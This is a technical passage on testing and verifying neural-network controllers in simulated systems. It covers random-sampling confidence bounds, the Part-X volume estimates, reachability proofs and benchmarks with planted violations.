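The tool Mosaic uses a simplified model to guide the search for violations in AI-controlled systems. According to *rq3 falsification*, a page of its results, Mosaic did best on 13 of 16 problems, with 30 attempts at each. On some of the others, a version that explored at random did better, so using the simplified model isn't always the best way to choose where to start.

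Rerunning the violations removes false alarms but can't recover violations that don't occur under the program. Suppose a tester fits a single linear law to the two-unit controller above, using measurements between 0 and 1. The law command = 2e fits these perfectly, but at e = 3 it gives 6, while the network gives −4. If that reversed command causes an accident, the program will drive safely in the situation where the network fails, and the search will never propose it. A program with a second branch could copy this controller exactly, but only if the tester had tried measurements above 1. The risk of missing a violation is greatest for faults peculiar to the network, which are the ones a tester of neural networks most wants to find. One precaution is to save part of the testing budget for the real network, starting with the tests that came closest to failing under the program.

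## What a search that finds nothing shows

A tester who has run thousands of simulations without finding a violation may want to conclude that the system is safe. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The search space includes every dangerous situation that could occur.
2. If the search space contained a violation, the search would have found it.
3. The model behaves like the real system, and the requirement rules out everything dangerous.

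A convenient format for the input signals can make the premise about the search space false. In Silvetti and colleagues' toy system, for example, no signal with ten equal segments can violate the requirement. The tester has to explain why the format leaves out nothing important, or use a method that covers every possible signal.

Evidence that the model matches the real machine has to come from outside the simulation, mainly from measurements of that machine. A small modelling choice can reverse the outcome. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for a neural network that must bring a pendulum into a given range of angles within half a second. Three tools proved that the network always succeeds if it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, which can model only networks that react continuously, found a starting point from which the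 same network fails.

The remaining premise is hard to judge because a weak search of an unsafe system and a thorough search of a safe one can both find no violations. With random sampling, the tester can at least calculate how much evidence of safety the misses provide.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fraction p of the search space violates the requirement. The chance that N independent random tests all miss is (1 − p)^N. To find the largest p that would still produce this outcome 5% of the time, set

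(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/N.

After N tests that find no violation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the violating fraction is below 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The competition usually allows ten runs of 1,500 simulations. If all 15,000 are random and none finds a violation, the bound is 3/15,000, or 0.0002. This happened with AT1, the 120 mph limit, although full throttle violates it. The competition reports no random sampling for the steam condenser, but Yaghoubi and Fainekos ran about 30,000 random simulations of it without finding a violation. That gives a bound of 0.0001, yet other searches have found counterexamples.

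In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) ran 250,000 random simulations of an F-16 starting at an altitude of 2,338.4 feet, and none ended in a crash. This gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.000012 on the probability of a crash, but a guided search found crashes from the same altitude.

None of these cases contradicts the rule, because it only puts an upper bound on the size of the violating region and can't show that the region is empty, however many tests are run. A bound of one in a million takes three million random tests without a failure, or 35 days at one second per test.

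### Why the rule doesn't apply to guided search

The rule multiplies together each test's chance of missing a violation, so it needs tests that are independent and drawn from the same distribution. A guided search selects tests based on earlier results and often places them close together. If it runs 1,500 simulations around one local minimum, the results give almost no information about the rest of the space.

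Treating a search's simulations as random tests can greatly understate how common violations are. ForeSee found no violation in any of its ten runs on CC2, which requires the gap between the last two cars to reach 15 regularly. Treating its 15,000 simulations as random tests would give an upper bound of 0.02% on the violating fraction, but random sampling gives an estimate of about 8%, 400 times higher.

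Whole runs can still be independent if each one starts afresh. After ten failed runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the same search has less than a 26% chance of success per run, since 0.74^10 is about 0.05. This limit applies only to the search's success rate and doesn't show that violations are rare. It would also hold for ForeSee on CC2, where violations are common.

As a simple precaution, testers can reserve part of the simulation budget for random tests. If 300 of 1,500 simulations are random and none finds a violation, the tester can claim an upper bound of 1% on the violation rate, regardless of how the guided search used the other 1,200.

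### Estimating the violating volume with Part-X

Pedrielli and colleagues designed Part-X to get more out of guided tests. It divides the search space into boxes and estimates how much of the space violates the requirement:

1. Simulate some evenly spread tests in a box, then add tests chosen by expected improvement, the rule that favours likely low scores.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the robustness scores in that box.
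3. Use the model to estimate the lowest and highest plausible robustness anywhere in the box.
4. Label the box safe if the lowest value is above zero, and violating if the highest value is below zero.
5. If neither is true, cut the box in half along a randomly chosen coordinate and repeat the process in each half.

Labelled boxes still receive some tests, mainly where a violation is most likely according to the model, and they can lose their label. The search ends when the budget runs out, or when every box is labelled or too small to cut. Part-X then uses the models to estimate the share of the space with negative robustness.

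This works well in a small space. On three standard two-dimensional test functions, with 5,000 tests per run, Pedrielli and colleagues got volumes within 4% of those from random sampling. They then tried the three-dimensional F-16 problem at several starting altitudes, with 50 runs each:

| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs with a crash | Random runs with a crash | Lowest robustness found by Part-X (feet) | Part-X's 95% interval for the violating fraction |
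|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | −38.5 | 0.00067 to 0.00070 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 | 15 | −0.45 | 0 to 0.000012 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | −0.04 | 0 to 0.0000093 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 | 0 to 0.0000088 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 | 0 to 0.00000005 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 | 0 to 0 |

The intervals at 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 feet are almost the same, although crashes exist at the lower altitude and Part-X found none at the higher one. Pedrielli and colleagues treat an interval that includes zero as inconclusive and let the engineer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The lowest robustness is more informative here because it rises by 0.1 feet for every 0.1 feet of starting altitude, which suggests that the crashes stop at about 2,338.45 feet.

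The volume is the chance that one random test would end in a crash, but Pedrielli and colleagues also describe it, incorrectly, as the probability that a violation exists. At 2,300 feet a violation certainly exists, while the volume is only 0.0007. An engineer who read that figure as the chance that the system is unsafe would badly underestimate it.

### Intervals of exactly zero

The 2026 competition report repeats Part-X intervals from 2025 for 43 combinations of requirement and input format, and some of these intervals can't be right. The table compares five of the intervals for step-shaped inputs with the fraction implied by random sampling. Part-X found a violation in every run on all five requirements.

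| Requirement | Part-X's 95% interval | Fraction implied by random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| AT52 (staying in second gear) | 0 to 0 | 0.013 |
| CCx (minimum gap between cars) | 0 to 0 | 0.0007 |
| AT54 (staying in fourth gear) | 0 to 0.077 | 0.021 |
| AT6b (speed limit at low engine speed) | 0.034 to 0.197 | 0.002 |
| CC5 (a condition on two gaps) | 0.21 to 0.59 | 0.027 |

Nine of the 43 intervals are exactly zero, but for at least five of them, Part-X or another tool found a violation in the same search space. Khandait and colleagues write that they "refrain from an in-depth analysis of these results".

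Part of the explanation is how Part-X calculates the intervals. In the F-16 results, they match the average estimate of the 50 runs plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations, cut off at zero. The width therefore depends on how much the runs differ. If every run wrongly estimates a volume of zero, the interval contains only zero.

A rare violation on a flat score could easily cause that mistake. Suppose a run scores 0.5 when it meets AT52 and −0.5 when it doesn't, and Part-X has recorded 66 passes and one failure. The average score is then 0.485, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Far from any tested point, the model predicts a robustness of at least 0.25 with high confidence. It treats the failure as an isolated point and the rest of the space as safe, although about one test in 74 fails.

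Part-X relies on cutting the space into boxes small enough for the score to be simple inside each one. In the competition, it could run up to 2,000 simulations and ran 20 new tests in each undecided box, which allows about 100 boxes. Seven rounds of halving would already produce 128. A typical box is therefore cut along at most seven of CCx's 40 coordinates and still covers the full range of at least 33.

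The guarantees in the Part-X paper also depend on assumptions that may not hold here. They require the score to be smooth within separate pieces of the space. They also require the settings of the Gaussian process, such as its length scales, to be known in advance, but Part-X estimates them from the tests. Finally, the model built from the initial tests must pass cross-validation, which checks how well it predicts tests left out of the fitting. A few dozen tests in 40 dimensions are too few to make that check reliable.

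Even if the assumptions hold, the theory doesn't justify an interval of zero. Pedrielli and colleagues start from a bound on the share of a box that the label gets wrong:

error ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where n is the number of tests in the box, α is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and P is a probability that the model supplies. In the best case P is 1. With α = 0.05, the bound is then 28% for 40 tests, and about 1% if all 2,000 tests are in one box. The bound also comes from a theorem about randomly drawn tests, while Part-X chooses many of its tests by expected improvement.

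The estimated volumes can also be too high, as on AT6b and CC5, possibly because Part-X can count a region as violating when its model's prediction there is only uncertain. Estimates of zero are a more serious problem for a safety argument, because they can be mistaken for proof that there are no violations.

### Proof by reachability analysis

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states at once instead of a single run. For a neural-network controller, it typically works like this:

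1. Start with a set that contains every allowed initial state.
2. Calculate limits on the commands that the network could give for any state in the set.
3. Calculate a new set that is certain to contain every state the plant could reach before the next command.
4. Repeat until the time is up, and check whether any of the sets overlaps the unsafe region.

If the calculated sets of reachable states don't overlap the unsafe states, every run of the model is safe, including those nobody has simulated. The proof also doesn't depend on a choice of control points, because it lets an external input take any value in its range at every moment. An overlap doesn't show whether the model can reach an unsafe state, because the calculated sets also include states it can't reach.

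The excess can grow quickly. The plant described earlier adds the command u = −0.5x to its state x once per second. If x starts between −1 and 1, its real range halves every second. A crude calculation ignores the link between u and x and simply adds their ranges, −0.5 to 0.5 and −1 to 1, which gives −1.5 to 1.5 after one second. After ten seconds, the calculated range is −58 to 58, while the real one is about −0.001 to 0.001. Modern tools avoid most of this excess by recording how the command depends on the state, but some remains at every step.

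A neural network makes the second step harder. A ReLU unit is simple if its weighted sum is always positive or always negative. If the sum can be either, the tool must approximate the unit or treat the two cases separately, and 20 such units give about a million combinations of cases. Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying a network is NP-complete even without a plant, so no efficient general method is known.

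Reachability analysis can't settle every case because the general problem is undecidable, as *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (2020) also notes. It is undecidable because a system with switching logic can imitate a computer. The system can store a whole number n as a physical quantity of size 2^(−n), add one by halving the quantity, and subtract one by doubling it. Two such quantities and enough switching logic can run any program. Deciding whether the system ever reaches a certain state then means deciding whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

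This argument applies only when quantities are exact and time is unlimited. A finite covering of the search space is enough to prove the system safe if the run has a fixed length, the system has a margin of safety, and the robustness changes at a limited rate. The obstacle is then the amount of computation required.

### What the tools can prove now

Sasaki and colleagues tested four reachability tools in 2026 on 12 groups of problems with neural-network controllers. These are some of the results:

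| System | State variables | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | all four tools, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | CORA in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | CROWN-Reach in 2.2 minutes, CORA in 6.9 minutes |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | all four tools, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | CORA only, for a smaller starting set |
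| Spacecraft docking | 4 | JuliaReach only, for a smaller starting set |

Dimension affects how hard a requirement is to prove, but it doesn't determine whether a tool can prove it. The quadrotor has three times as many state variables as the spacecraft, yet two tools proved its requirement for the whole starting set, which no tool managed for the spacecraft. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting set into 1,024 boxes and analysed each separately. JuliaReach proved the requirement only after shrinking the ranges of six starting values by a factor of 100 each, which leaves a trillionth of the original set.

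The cart-and-pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so any excess can build up over 500 steps. CORA's proof covers 40% of each variable's starting range, or about 2.6% of the starting set. For the spacecraft, JuliaReach's proof covers half the range of each starting velocity, or a quarter of the starting set. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the non-linear requirement. The speed limit rises steadily with the distance to the target, but speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares of the state variables.

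The training method greatly affected how long a proof took on the navigation problem. Both networks have two layers of 64 units, but the robust one was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA proved the requirement in 2.3 seconds for the robust network and 412 seconds for the ordinary one. An engineer who wants a proof can therefore train the controller to make one easier, unless the network already exists.

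The networks in these problems have at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. InnoCube's network is small, but it has 39 inputs. The networks in these problems are all feedforward, meaning they keep no memory between steps, unlike the recurrent network that controls the steam condenser. The starting sets are often narrow too. In the cruise-control problem, for instance, each car's initial speed varies by only 0.2.

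Reachability tools benefit from falsification. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, and CROWN-Reach includes a falsifier. On the airplane problem, which has 12 state variables, JuliaReach found a violation in two seconds by setting all the initial values to their maximum. Because the controller fails, no proof of its safety was possible.

### Systems with planted violations

When testers can't prove that a system is safe, they can measure how good their search is by running it on systems known to contain a violation. If the search finds nothing there, it has failed, whereas finding nothing on an ordinary benchmark could also mean that the system is safe.

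FalBenchGen generates systems for this kind of test. It starts from a formula, creates input and output signals that fit it, and trains a neural network to reproduce them. The competition's five synthetic systems, SB1 to SB5, are such networks. Kundu and colleagues explain that the training data for each one was designed for a single safety requirement. A trained network only approximates its data, so someone has to run the planted counterexample on the finished network to confirm that it still violates the requirement.

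These are the 2026 results, with ten runs per tool:

| System | ForeSee | Best result of any tool |
|---|---|---|
| SB1 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| SB2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| SB3 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| SB4 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| SB5 | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Another tool reported three violations on SB1, so ForeSee's failures there were failures of the search. However, the competition's independent checker doesn't yet support these systems, so it couldn't confirm those violations. Khandait and colleagues don't report a confirmed counterexample for SB2, so finding no violations there is as ambiguous as it is on any other system. Publishing the planted input with each system would resolve this ambiguity.

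With enough planted violations, a tester could calculate how much a failed search should lower the estimated chance of a violation. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can violate its requirement, and a single run of the search finds half of all planted violations, as ForeSee did on SB3 to SB5. One failed run lowers the engineer's estimate from 50% to 33%. Ten failed runs would lower it to 0.1%, if each run had the same independent chance of success.

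The results on SB1 show why that last figure would be far too optimistic. ForeSee failed in all ten runs on SB1, although it succeeded in half its runs on the other three systems. A search that is badly suited to a system keeps failing for the same reason, so repeating it adds little evidence. The planted violations have to resemble the ones the engineer is worried about.

The closest match is usually a modified version of the same system. Lowering the F-16's starting altitude to 2,300 feet creates a problem with known crashes and leaves the aircraft and its controller unchanged. The tester can then raise the altitude step by step and record where the search starts to miss crashes. At 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a crash in only 4 of 50 runs, so a single run that found no crash would be almost no evidence of safety.
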